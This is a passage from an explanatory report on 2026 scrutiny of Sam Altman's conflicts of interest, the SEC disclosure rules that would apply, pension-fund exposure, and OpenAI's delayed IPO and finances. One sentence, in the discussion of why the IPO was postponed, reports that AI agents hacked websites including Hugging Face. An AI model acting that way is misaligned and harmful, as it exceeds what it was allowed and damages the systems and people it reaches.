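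It is easier to show that Republicans were selective. Raw Story, a left-leaning news site, contrasted their interest in Altman with their refusal to investigate a $500 million investment by United Arab Emirates officials in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. It also mentioned the $400 million aeroplane that Qatar gave Trump for his presidential library. The closest parallel to Altman's case is Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump's investment in a Kazakh mining company to which the US government awarded a very large loan. Democrats on Comer's committee keep a "Trump Family Digital Grift Wealth Tracker" on their website.

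This is a fair criticism of the committee. Its main job is to oversee the federal government, so a president's family is much closer to its remit than the investments of a private company's chief executive. Its choice of targets would also be a reason to read any report it publishes on OpenAI with care, because a committee that picks targets for political reasons may pick evidence the same way. But Altman's conflicts are no smaller if Republicans ignore somebody else's. Comer's requests were also fairly neutral, since a good conflicts policy would have helped OpenAI's defence.

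*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes an earlier letter in which OpenAI defended its restructuring plans. Critics objected that the company had lumped civil society groups together with Musk and so avoided their concerns. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI has called Musk's lawsuit part of "an ongoing pattern of harassment", but the company doesn't seem to have said anything similar about Comer.

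### Democrats had asked first

Two Democrats asked OpenAI much the same questions 21 months before Comer did, which is the best reason to take his seriously. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote of his "numerous reported conflicts of interest" (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They cited his stake in Reddit and his investment of more than $1 million in Rain AI, a startup whose chips OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy for $51 million.

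| | Warren and Trahan | Comer |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 8 August 2024 | 8 May 2026 |
| Deadline | 22 August 2024 | 22 May 2026 |
| Main concern | Protection of whistleblowers, and conflicts that might weaken safety | Charitable money raising the value of startups |
| Conflicts policy | A copy of the new policy | All policies since 2015 |
| Audit committee | A list of its investigations into Altman's conflicts, and how each ended | A briefing and all related documents |
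| Recusal | Whether anyone had required Altman to recuse himself or sell holdings | No direct question |

Warren and Trahan asked better questions. A company can have a good policy and never apply it, so a list of investigations and recusals would be more informative than the policy alone. They also feared a different harm, that Altman's outside stakes would give him more reason to release products quickly, whatever the safety concerns. Like Comer, they drew heavily on the Journal's reporting, so the two letters aren't independent evidence that Altman did anything wrong. The letters do show that people who had no wish to help Musk found the same gap in OpenAI's disclosures.

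Warren has also challenged Musk. On 10 June 2026 she asked the SEC to delay the IPO of his company SpaceX, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). She objected to the control that Musk and other insiders would keep, and warned that index funds would force millions of people to own the shares. The Republican attorneys general had made a similar argument about index funds and OpenAI a month earlier. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition, which has no evident tie to either party's leaders, separately asked the SEC to require OpenAI to fully disclose its governance risks.

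## Ten attorneys general ask the securities regulator to look closely

Ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC on 12 May, worried that OpenAI's IPO could leave their states' pension funds owning its shares whether or not they trusted Altman. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the letter to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. The other nine signatories came from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. All ten are Republicans, according to Montana Public Radio's *AG calls for scrutiny of OpenAI; Ocasio-Cortez in Missoula; MT cities grow*.

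Early reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Decoder counted only six attorneys general. The Journal, which had seen a copy of the letter, named Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The West Virginia Attorney General listed all ten states. The Journal may have seen a copy that circulated before the other four signed, though nobody seems to have explained the difference.

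The letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and told the SEC that it "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after an IPO. Montana Public Radio quoted Knudsen accusing Altman of "undisclosed conflicts of interest". That accusation is only partly accurate for Helion, because Altman had disclosed his interest to OpenAI's board but kept its size from the public.

### What they want OpenAI to publish

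According to Columbia Gorge News, the attorneys general want OpenAI's filings to disclose:

- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or might do so in future;
- every deal in which he sought OpenAI's money or custom for a company he had a stake in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it;
- the circumstances of his firing in November 2023, including the board's findings about his candour and his failure to disclose outside investments, and what OpenAI has done since to fix these problems;
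- how OpenAI will manage and disclose his conflicts after the IPO.

The history of deals Altman sought would be the most useful of these, because it would include the ones OpenAI turned down, such as the $500 million investment in Helion. Comer had asked mainly for policies and the audit committee's records, while the attorneys general asked what Altman had proposed and what the directors did about it.

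In their request about the firing, the attorneys general assume that the board made a finding about undisclosed investments, but nobody has established that it did. The board said in 2023 that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing and published only a summary. There may be no detailed findings for OpenAI to disclose.

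### Would pension funds really be "forced buyers"?

A stock market index is a list of companies weighted mostly by size, and an index fund tracks it by buying their shares. The attorneys general reasoned that OpenAI would join the main indexes soon after its IPO, that index funds would then have to buy its shares, and that state pension plans hold such funds. Teachers and police officers would then own part of OpenAI through their pensions without anyone having decided that it was a good investment. In their letter, the attorneys general called the pension plans likely "forced buyers", Bloomberg Law reported.

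How soon OpenAI would join depends on the index. The table draws on the rules of Nasdaq (2026) and S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), those in FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026), and the comparison in Vanguard's *Help clients stay grounded on moonshot IPOs* (2026).

| Index | Earliest entry after an IPO | Main conditions for a company like OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CRSP US Total Market (now run by Morningstar) | About 5 trading days | Enough shares in public hands, by percentage or by value |
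| Russell US indexes | 5 trading days | The public holds 5% of shares and votes, or will within 12 months |
| S&P Total Market | About 5 trading days | Enough shares in public hands, by percentage or by value |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | Main listing on Nasdaq, and a size that ranks among the index's top 40 |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | A profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined, and 10% of shares in public hands |

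The attorneys general were partly predicting rules that did not yet exist. FTSE Russell adopted its five-day rule on 26 May, two weeks after the letter. On 8 June S&P relaxed a requirement that could have kept companies with few publicly traded shares out of its total-market index. But S&P refused to make similar exceptions for the S&P 500. OpenAI loses money, so funds that follow the S&P 500 might not buy its shares for years.

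SpaceX soon provided a test when its shares began trading on 12 June. Morningstar (2026) added them to its total-market index after five trading days, and they joined the Nasdaq-100 in early July (Quartz, 2026). More than $2 trillion of investors' money follows the Morningstar index, which SpaceX entered at a weight of 0.15%. If the managers of that money all copied the index exactly, they would have had to buy about $3 billion of SpaceX shares.

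State pension plans differ in how much they rely on index funds. Montana's main plan for public employees had 26.5% of its money in US shares in June 2025, according to the profile *Montana Board of Investment*, but it is unclear how much of that follows an index. Oklahoma's $26 billion teachers' pension system may be a better example. Its staff and consultants recommended moving its entire share portfolio into index funds, with 70% in one that tracks the Russell 3000, according to Dakota's *Public Plan Minutes* (2026). A plan invested that way could own a small stake in OpenAI about a week after the IPO.

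"Forced" is still a bit strong, because pension boards don't have to use index funds. They could hire managers to choose shares, or pay for a custom fund that leaves OpenAI out. Florida law already stops the state's pension fund from directly holding some companies that do business in Iran. But most boards would probably buy OpenAI, because exclusions cost money and a board that leaves out a trillion-dollar company will have to explain itself if the shares do well.

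### How much OpenAI would a pension plan own?

It would own very little at first. Most indexes weight a company by its *float*, the shares the public can trade, rather than by its whole valuation. SpaceX was worth $2.4 trillion when it joined Morningstar's index, but only 4.5% of that was float, so it was just the 106th largest holding.

Suppose a state pension plan has $10 billion and keeps 26.5% of it, or $2.65 billion, in a fund that tracks the whole US market. Also suppose OpenAI lists at a valuation of $1 trillion with a float of 5%, or $50 billion. SpaceX had a weight of 0.15% with a float of $109.2 billion, so OpenAI's would be about 0.07%. The plan would own about $1.8 million of OpenAI stock.

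The holding would then grow. Insiders usually agree not to sell for some months after an IPO, a restriction called a *lock-up*. When it ends, their shares start to count as float and index funds have to buy more. The buying may therefore come in stages, as the investment firm William Blair pointed out about SpaceX. The right-hand column below assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft keep all their shares and that the remaining 47% of the company becomes float.

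| | At the IPO | After the lock-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Float | $50 billion | $470 billion |
| OpenAI's weight in the index | 0.07% | 0.64% |
| The plan's holding | $1.8 million | $17 million |
| The plan's loss if OpenAI's share price halves | $0.9 million | $8.5 million |
| The plan's share of $500 million wasted on a bad deal | $900 | $8,500 |

The attorneys general warned that self-dealing by Altman could create "enormous financial risk" for pensions and individual investors. These numbers suggest a much smaller risk. If OpenAI had bought $500 million of Helion shares and lost every dollar, a $10 billion pension plan would have lost less than the price of a used car. A scandal could do more damage, because investors who stopped trusting Altman might sell, and OpenAI's market value could fall by far more than the amount he had wasted. But even if OpenAI lost half its value, the plan would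 lose less than 0.1% of its assets.

Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 would hold proportionally more of OpenAI in the early months, because that index can count up to three times a company's float. With OpenAI at a weight of 0.07%, investors following Morningstar's index would together need about $1.4 billion of its shares in the first week or so. That combined demand is a good reason to want full disclosure, although no single pension plan would have much at stake.

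### What the SEC can do about it

Montana Public Radio said that companies need the SEC's approval before the public can buy their shares. This is true in the narrow sense that a company cannot sell its shares until the SEC declares its S-1 "effective". The SEC's staff first read the S-1 and send the company written comments, asking it to add or clarify information. The company revises the document, often several times, until the staff have no more comments.

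The SEC checks whether investors have the information they need. It can't turn a company down because the shares are overpriced or the chief executive is untrustworthy, and every prospectus must carry a notice that the SEC has not approved the shares. If an S-1 contains a false statement or omits something important, the SEC can block or suspend the sale, and it can sue later if the problem comes to light after the IPO. The attorneys general demanded in their letter that Altman's conflicts of interest end, but Atkins could only insist that OpenAI describe them properly.

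American states have less power over share sales than they once did, which helps explain why ten state attorneys general had to ask a federal agency for help. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying into Apple's IPO because its regulators thought the shares were too risky. Congress took that power away in 1996 for shares listed on the major exchanges, though states can still sue over fraud.

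### Which of Altman's stakes would OpenAI have to disclose?

The main rule is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their filings. It covers any transaction of more than $120,000 between the company and a "related person", or in which such a person has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, anyone who owns more than 5% of the company's voting shares, and their immediate families. Altman would count because he is both a director and an executive officer.

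For each transaction, OpenAI would have to name the related person and describe his interest, including any position or stake in the other company. It would also have to give the approximate value of the deal and of his interest in it. An S-1 normally covers the last three financial years and the current one. If OpenAI published its S-1 in 2027, after completing its accounts for 2026, it would have to disclose transactions back to the start of 2024, just early enough to include its first agreement with Helion.

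But the rule has an exception that matters a lot for the stakes shown in court. A company doesn't have to report an interest that comes only from owning part of another company, as long as all the related persons together own less than 10% of that other company. The exception still applies if a related person sits on the other company's board.

| Company | Altman's share of it | Would Item 404 require disclosure? |
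|---|---|---|
| Helion | About a third | Yes |
| Retro Biosciences | Not reported | Yes, if his $258 million stake was 10% or more, which would mean Retro was worth $2.6 billion or less |
| Reddit | 7.6% to 8.7% in 2024, since sold | Probably not |
| Stripe | Under 1% | Probably not |
| Cerebras | Far below 1% | Probably not, unless other OpenAI insiders owned enough to bring the total to 10% |

The most striking omission is the Reddit deal, which added $69 million to the holdings of Altman and his affiliates. OpenAI could probably leave it out of this part of its S-1, but might include it, just as it chose to mention Altman's shareholding when it announced the deal. The SEC also requires companies to add any information needed to keep the rest of a filing from being misleading, and its staff could press OpenAI on this. But the attorneys general asked for disclosure of all of Altman's stakes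 in OpenAI's business partners, with no 10% threshold, which is considerably more than Item 404 requires.

The attorneys general also asked about rejected deals, which goes beyond the rule. Item 404 covers transactions that took place or that the company is currently proposing, so it would not normally require OpenAI to mention the $500 million that Altman wanted for Helion.

Even where the rule applies, the figure it requires could leave out most of Altman's benefit. Suppose OpenAI paid Helion $100 million for electricity. OpenAI might report Altman's interest in the deal as about $31 million, based on his share of Helion. He could gain more if the contract led new investors to value Helion at billions more. The rule doesn't specifically require OpenAI to disclose that gain, so OpenAI would have to do so only if it was important to investors for some other reason.

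Item 404 also requires a company to describe its policy for reviewing these transactions, including which deals it covers, what standard applies, who reviews them and whether the policy is in writing. OpenAI would have to identify any reportable deal for which it had not followed the policy. These disclosures would be new and useful, since OpenAI has published so little about its safeguards. But a policy could satisfy the rule and still let Altman propose a deal with his own company and argue for it until the final vote.

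### Could investors do anything with the information?

Disclosing Altman's conflicts would let ordinary investors who dislike them decide not to buy OpenAI stock, but index funds can't make that choice. This is a problem for the attorneys general, who asked for disclosure to protect people who would own OpenAI through index funds.

Disclosure would still help these people indirectly. Other investors do read filings, and if the S-1 revealed something bad they would offer less for the shares, so the index funds would pay less too. This protection works best if the information comes out before the IPO, because a year later the index funds will already have bought at the higher price.

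Shareholders who can't sell can usually object by voting against the directors. Fund managers such as Vanguard vote on behalf of millions of savers. At OpenAI, though, the Foundation appoints every director. Unless OpenAI changes that arrangement before its IPO, outside shareholders could not replace the board that employs Altman.

Stock exchange rules would help a little more. Both Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require a company's audit committee, or another group of independent directors, to review related-party transactions. The New York exchange also requires those directors to block a deal they find to be against the interests of the company and its shareholders. But both exchanges take their definition of these transactions from Item 404, so a deal like Reddit's could escape review for the same reason it could escape disclosure.

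The exchanges also normally require a majority of directors to be independent. They exempt companies in which one holder controls more than half of the votes for directors, and OpenAI would probably qualify because of the Foundation's powers. It would still need a fully independent audit committee.

Lawsuits are probably the strongest check. If an S-1 contains an important false statement or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving it meant to deceive them. The chief executive has to sign the S-1 and can be personally liable, so Altman would have good reason to make sure the section on his investments was complete.

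Shareholders can also sue directors and officers on the company's behalf for putting their own interests first. Any money they win usually goes to the company. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where a conflicted deal is generally safe from such a suit if directors with no stake in it approve it in good faith and know the important facts. Since 2025, Delaware law has specified that these facts include the conflicted person's role in starting and negotiating the deal. OpenAI's directors would therefore need to know what Altman did before he recused himself, as well as what he owned.

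Pension plans may find it hard to bring these cases themselves. When a plan invests through an index fund, the fund owns the OpenAI shares, so the fund's manager usually decides whether to sue.

### What has happened since the letter

The SEC does not seem to have responded publicly to the attorneys general, and none of the ten appears to have announced further action. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the letter when Bloomberg Law asked.

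Although the SEC has been silent, its staff could have asked about Altman's investments in their confidential comments on the draft S-1, which OpenAI submitted on 8 June. The SEC publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after it declares an S-1 effective. Since OpenAI has put off its IPO, outsiders may not see any of it until 2027 or later.

The SEC may not be especially strict. Under Atkins it has brought fewer enforcement cases against Wall Street, according to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. It has also proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations, as campaigners from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition complained in Fortune (2026). The campaigners want the SEC to pause the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. If the SEC adopts its proposals before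 OpenAI publishes an S-1, the attorneys general may get less information than under the current rules.

SpaceX's listing isn't an encouraging precedent either. About a week before the attorneys general wrote, SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings carefully because it doubted the company's financial figures. Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked for a delay, but the shares began trading two days after her request.

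The May letter is separate from the much larger investigation that became public in June, in which 42 attorneys general were looking into whether OpenAI had harmed its users. That group sent OpenAI a subpoena, while the letter only asked the SEC to act. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the subpoena as a way to gather information and not a formal accusation. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and pointed to its protections for children. Florida signed the letter about Altman's investments and then, on 1 June, sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. That complaint names Altman personally, according to The Next Web (2026), but it treats ChatGPT as a defective product and is not about his investments.

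## The share sale, from confidential filing to postponement

OpenAI filed confidentially for its IPO on 8 June 2026, three weeks after Musk lost his case. The verdict had removed most of the risk that a court would unwind the for-profit company. Musk had promised to appeal, and OpenAI would probably have to mention the remaining risk in its S-1, but that risk no longer prevented a listing.

OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, which raised $65 billion on 28 May at a valuation of $965 billion. PitchBook (2026) noted that this was the first time Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's. Anthropic filed its own confidential draft on 1 June.

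A confidential filing doesn't commit a company to going public. OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it expected a leak, according to The Paypers, and it named no date, share price or valuation, so strictly speaking it never had a date to postpone. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the timing "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and said the filing gave it the option to list sooner if that proved best.

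Dey reported in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* that a source had told Reuters the IPO could come as early as September and value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion. PitchBook expected Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to lead a listing in the last quarter of the year at about the same valuation.

### What outsiders learned about OpenAI's accounts

The draft S-1 appears to have stayed secret, although some coverage suggested otherwise. The headline of Chang (2026), *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, says the filing revealed OpenAI's largest obligations. But The Information took the $665 billion figure it reported in June from OpenAI's financial statements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* (2026). OpenAI had also given private investors the same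 figure, as of December 2025, in a March document that Newsfilter described.

The $665 billion consists of purchase commitments, mostly for computing power. They don't count as debt because suppliers have not yet delivered what OpenAI agreed to buy. The commitments run through 2030, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*. Spread evenly over five years, they would come to $133 billion a year, about ten times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI could cancel or renegotiate.

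OpenAI had no debt at the end of March and spent $46 million on buildings and equipment in the first quarter, less than the software company Salesforce. The Next Web calls this "suspiciously clean", which is a bit unfair, because renting computers instead of buying them is ordinary. Still, an investor who looked only at OpenAI's debts would badly underestimate what it has promised to pay.

The Information also reported that about 72% of OpenAI's "cost of revenue" went to related parties such as Microsoft. Cost of revenue means the direct cost of serving customers, such as running ChatGPT. It excludes research, marketing and most salaries, so the 72% is not a share of OpenAI's total spending.

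The first-quarter results give a rough idea of the difference. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion, an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a gross margin of 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Its total costs were therefore about $15 billion, including about $3.5 billion in cost of revenue. If related parties received 72% of the cost of revenue, they got about $2.5 billion, or a sixth of total costs. They probably received much more through OpenAI's research budget.

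OpenAI's full-year accounts for 2025 support this. They were leaked to Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, who reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, but the Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, half of its total costs. That included $10.6 billion for research and development and $6 billion for cost of revenue. The $6 billion was about 80% of OpenAI's total cost of revenue, so the 72% reported for early 2026 is believable.

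Much less money came the other way. In 2025, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid $303 million. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *OpenAI, adding it up* that these two shareholders provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

### Microsoft's conflict and Altman's

Microsoft counts as a related party because it owns about 27% of OpenAI, not because of anything Altman owns. It has its own conflict of interest. If OpenAI overpaid Microsoft by $100 million for computing power, Microsoft would lose about $27 million of that as a shareholder, for a net gain of about $73 million.

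But Microsoft doesn't decide what OpenAI pays. Altman runs OpenAI, and because he owns no direct shares in it, he has little to lose himself if it overpays Helion.

Most of the $665 billion in commitments is for computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Cerebras has by far the largest contract among the suppliers that Altman is known to own part of. Even at $20 billion, that contract would be only about 3% of the commitments, and his stake in Cerebras is tiny. Helion has no known contract for a fixed amount of power. Published summaries of the 2025 accounts name Microsoft and SoftBank as related parties but none of Altman's startups.

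An investor worried about whether OpenAI gets good terms should therefore look more closely at Microsoft. The large related-party figures are poor evidence of self-dealing by Altman, although OpenAI would have to cover both kinds of transaction in an S-1 and headline writers are likely to confuse them.

### How the listing slipped into 2027

The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, and Bloomberg followed a day later. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) says Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI had not yet set a date or held the meetings with investors that usually come before an IPO.

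The reports hurt SoftBank most. It expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shares fell as much as 13%.

Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had apparently doubted the timetable well before then. Friedman's *OpenAI’s Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen* described reports from the spring that Altman was pushing for a quick IPO while Friar questioned it. In a joint statement on 27 April, she and Altman called the reports of a split "ridiculous" and said they agreed about buying computing power, but that doesn't mean they agreed about when to list. In August Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027.

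Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 in an interview with Fortune on Friday 11 September. Ma reported him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he said he was happy to do the safety work as a private company.

### Raising money in private

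Within days, news emerged that OpenAI was talking to private investors. They offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

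Journalists have reported many valuations of OpenAI, and only two of the ones below are prices that investors agreed to pay.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Agreed in a $122 billion private round |
| June | Up to $1 trillion | A forecast for the IPO |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | What private investors offered |
| Mid-September | $1.5 trillion | What OpenAI thought it was worth |
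| September | At least $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's target for a $30 billion round |
| November | $1.25 trillion | Agreed for the first $11 billion of a smaller round |

OpenAI secured the $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). It then struggled to find the rest. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a financial adviser who said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and who described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

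OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI does face difficulties, but some headlines overstate them. The price investors accepted in November was nearly 50% higher than the March price.

### Why did OpenAI wait?

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI expected a better price later. Ma recalls that the New York Times named SpaceX's IPO as a top consideration in June. SpaceX had raised $85 billion, and its shares jumped before quickly falling. Investors who have just lost money on one huge technology company may be less eager to buy another. The renewed war with Iran had also pushed up oil prices and unsettled markets.

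Anthropic, however, listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had first expected. Faisal says it raised more than $100 billion, while Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, says $81 billion. By either account, public investors were willing to put a huge amount of money into an AI company, so OpenAI could probably have listed in 2026 if it had accepted the price on offer.

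The $1 trillion target fits the June reports well but explains less of what happened later. By September, private investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI still ruled out an IPO. Perhaps Altman's target had risen, or he doubted that public investors would pay as much without the extra rights that private investors often negotiate.

Recent events are consistent with Altman's own explanation. AI agents had recently hacked websites, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work.

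He also told Fortune that a listing could get in the way because OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A private company has more room to delay its best product for safety reasons. If a listed company did so, its share price might fall the same day, reducing the value of the shares its employees received as pay.

The biggest problem with this explanation is that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks before the interview. When Friar told staff in August to expect 2027, she said the listing might come sooner if growth held up, which is a business condition, not a safety one.

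Staying private also doesn't remove the pressure to make money. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and they will want it back with a profit. An IPO would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which is supposed to protect the mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development the day after Altman's interview but still took his company public two months later.

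Safety concerns may well have made Altman more comfortable with waiting, and may have ended any remaining chance of a listing in 2026, but they are unlikely to be why OpenAI first decided to wait.

OpenAI's finances could be a reason to hurry the share sale or to delay it. The third-quarter revenue below is from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and the operating loss is from Landymore.

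| | 2025 | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $5.7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Loss for each $1 of revenue | $1.60 | $1.63 | About $1.35 |

The Next Web also reported an "adjusted" loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, often including shares given to staff, so the two losses don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI lost more in the third quarter than in the first, but its revenue grew faster than its loss.

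In the spring OpenAI could easily afford to delay its IPO. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of the first quarter, after using $3.7 billion during the quarter. At that rate the money would have lasted almost five years. *OpenAI’s IPO strategy* (2026), by the CFO, argued in August that these reserves let OpenAI choose when to go public. Employees could also sell some of their shares privately, which reduced staff pressure for an IPO.

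That comfort won't last if OpenAI spends as planned. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion in 2028 alone, even if its sales double that year. The whole $73 billion would last about ten months at that rate. OpenAI will therefore need a lot of new money, and its trouble filling a $20 billion private round makes a listing in 2027 look more necessary than it did in September.

A company with large losses may also want better results to show before it publishes its accounts. OpenAI had reportedly missed some internal targets for revenue and users by June. In the autumn it told investors that its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales projected over a year, was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion it had signalled earlier. OpenAI had changed how it counted revenue and had not lost $20 billion of business, although Landymore describes the difference as a plunge. Axios'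 *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's does. The confusion can't have helped investors to trust OpenAI's numbers.

No published account of the IPO delay, from the June reports to those in December, seems to attribute it to Comer's inquiry or the attorneys general's letter, although a wish to avoid questions about Altman's investments remains a possible reason. Chang connects the IPO filing to scrutiny of Altman's holdings because of what a listing would expose, but doesn't offer this as a reason for the delay.

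Altman benefits from the delay because he avoids a detailed public description of his interests for now. But OpenAI sent its draft to the SEC four weeks after the inquiries became public, which it had no need to do if it was trying to escape questions. The inquiries have also produced no visible pressure since May. A year's delay wouldn't help much either, because he would face most of the same disclosures in 2027. There is no direct evidence that avoiding scrutiny was a motive for the delay, but it is impossible to rule out without internal records.

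### What the delay keeps from the public

OpenAI's S-1 and the disclosures that the attorneys general asked for will stay unpublished as long as OpenAI postpones its IPO. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October, 21 weeks after filing it confidentially. At the same pace, OpenAI's would have appeared in early November.

For now, private investors know more than the public. The document they received in March resembled a prospectus and listed risks such as OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and a possible conflict involving its main chip manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. OpenAI also sends financial documents to its shareholders, which is how The Information learned the first-quarter results. It is unclear whether any of this material covers Altman's stakes. Large investors can ask about them before investing, but people whose pension funds later buy the shares can't.

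Landymore reports that even some private investors found OpenAI's finances frustratingly opaque. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with those Anthropic has filed with the SEC, which investors can now do themselves. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

Anthropic's S-1 also described who controls the company. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes through a single share held by their company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that control. Their control ends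 if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

These terms leave public shareholders with almost no power, but investors could read them before buying and work out what the founders would keep and when they would lose it. Outsiders still don't know the equivalent facts about Altman: the size of his indirect stake through Y Combinator, whether the board plans to give him shares before the IPO, and what rules apply when OpenAI deals with his companies.

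Waiting could also mean that OpenAI has to disclose less of its history. If the IPO were postponed again, to 2028, the period covered would begin in 2025, and OpenAI might not have to describe its 2024 agreement with Helion unless the agreement was still in force.

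## What the affair did to public opinion of AI companies

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, called the situation "a little bit unfortunate for the AI industry" in an Associated Press report. Semafor repeated the quotation without naming her while Altman was on the witness stand in May. The AP report also quoted her as saying the trial was "not looking good for any of them", so she meant Musk as well as Altman. She said the public already had a negative view of AI, which seemed to be getting worse.

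In a text exchange about a possible settlement, Musk warned Greg Brockman that the trial would make him and Altman "the most hated men in America".

### How the damage was supposed to spread

*Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (Field, 2026) made the fullest case that the affair harmed the whole industry. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, but jurors heard that several of them could not deal honestly with one another. Field asked why, if that is true, they control an industry that could upend everyone's lives.

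People who ask that question might want stricter regulation. They might also want the leading companies to have less power, as Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

Public hostility can also cost AI companies money. Communities were already resisting data centres before the trial, and developers cancelled a record number of them in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that these setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors. AI companies that can't get enough computing power will grow more slowly, and their shares will be worth less.

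Commentators said less about the risk to hiring. A researcher with offers from several AI companies might turn down the one whose chief executive she distrusts. Shubha Ghosh, the law professor, told AP he doubted that, regardless of the verdict, Altman would stay in the job, but Altman has stayed.

This theory is weakest where it generalizes from one company to the whole industry. OpenAI came 68th and its rival Anthropic 15th in a reputation ranking of 100 well-known companies, according to Axios (2026). The ranking appeared the day after the verdict, so respondents had answered before they knew the result. People seem to distinguish between AI companies, and someone who stopped trusting OpenAI might switch to Anthropic.

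In the same survey, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. Since Republicans thought better of the company than Democrats did, the Republican inquiries into Altman look less like a response to voters.

### Reasons to expect little harm

Gizmodo's *Who Won the Elon Musk vs OpenAI Trial?* argued that Altman had little to lose because not many people trusted him already. It also argued that Musk damaged his own reputation more than anyone else did. He repeatedly lost his temper in court after claiming that he never does, and he left for China with President Trump although the judge had not excused him.

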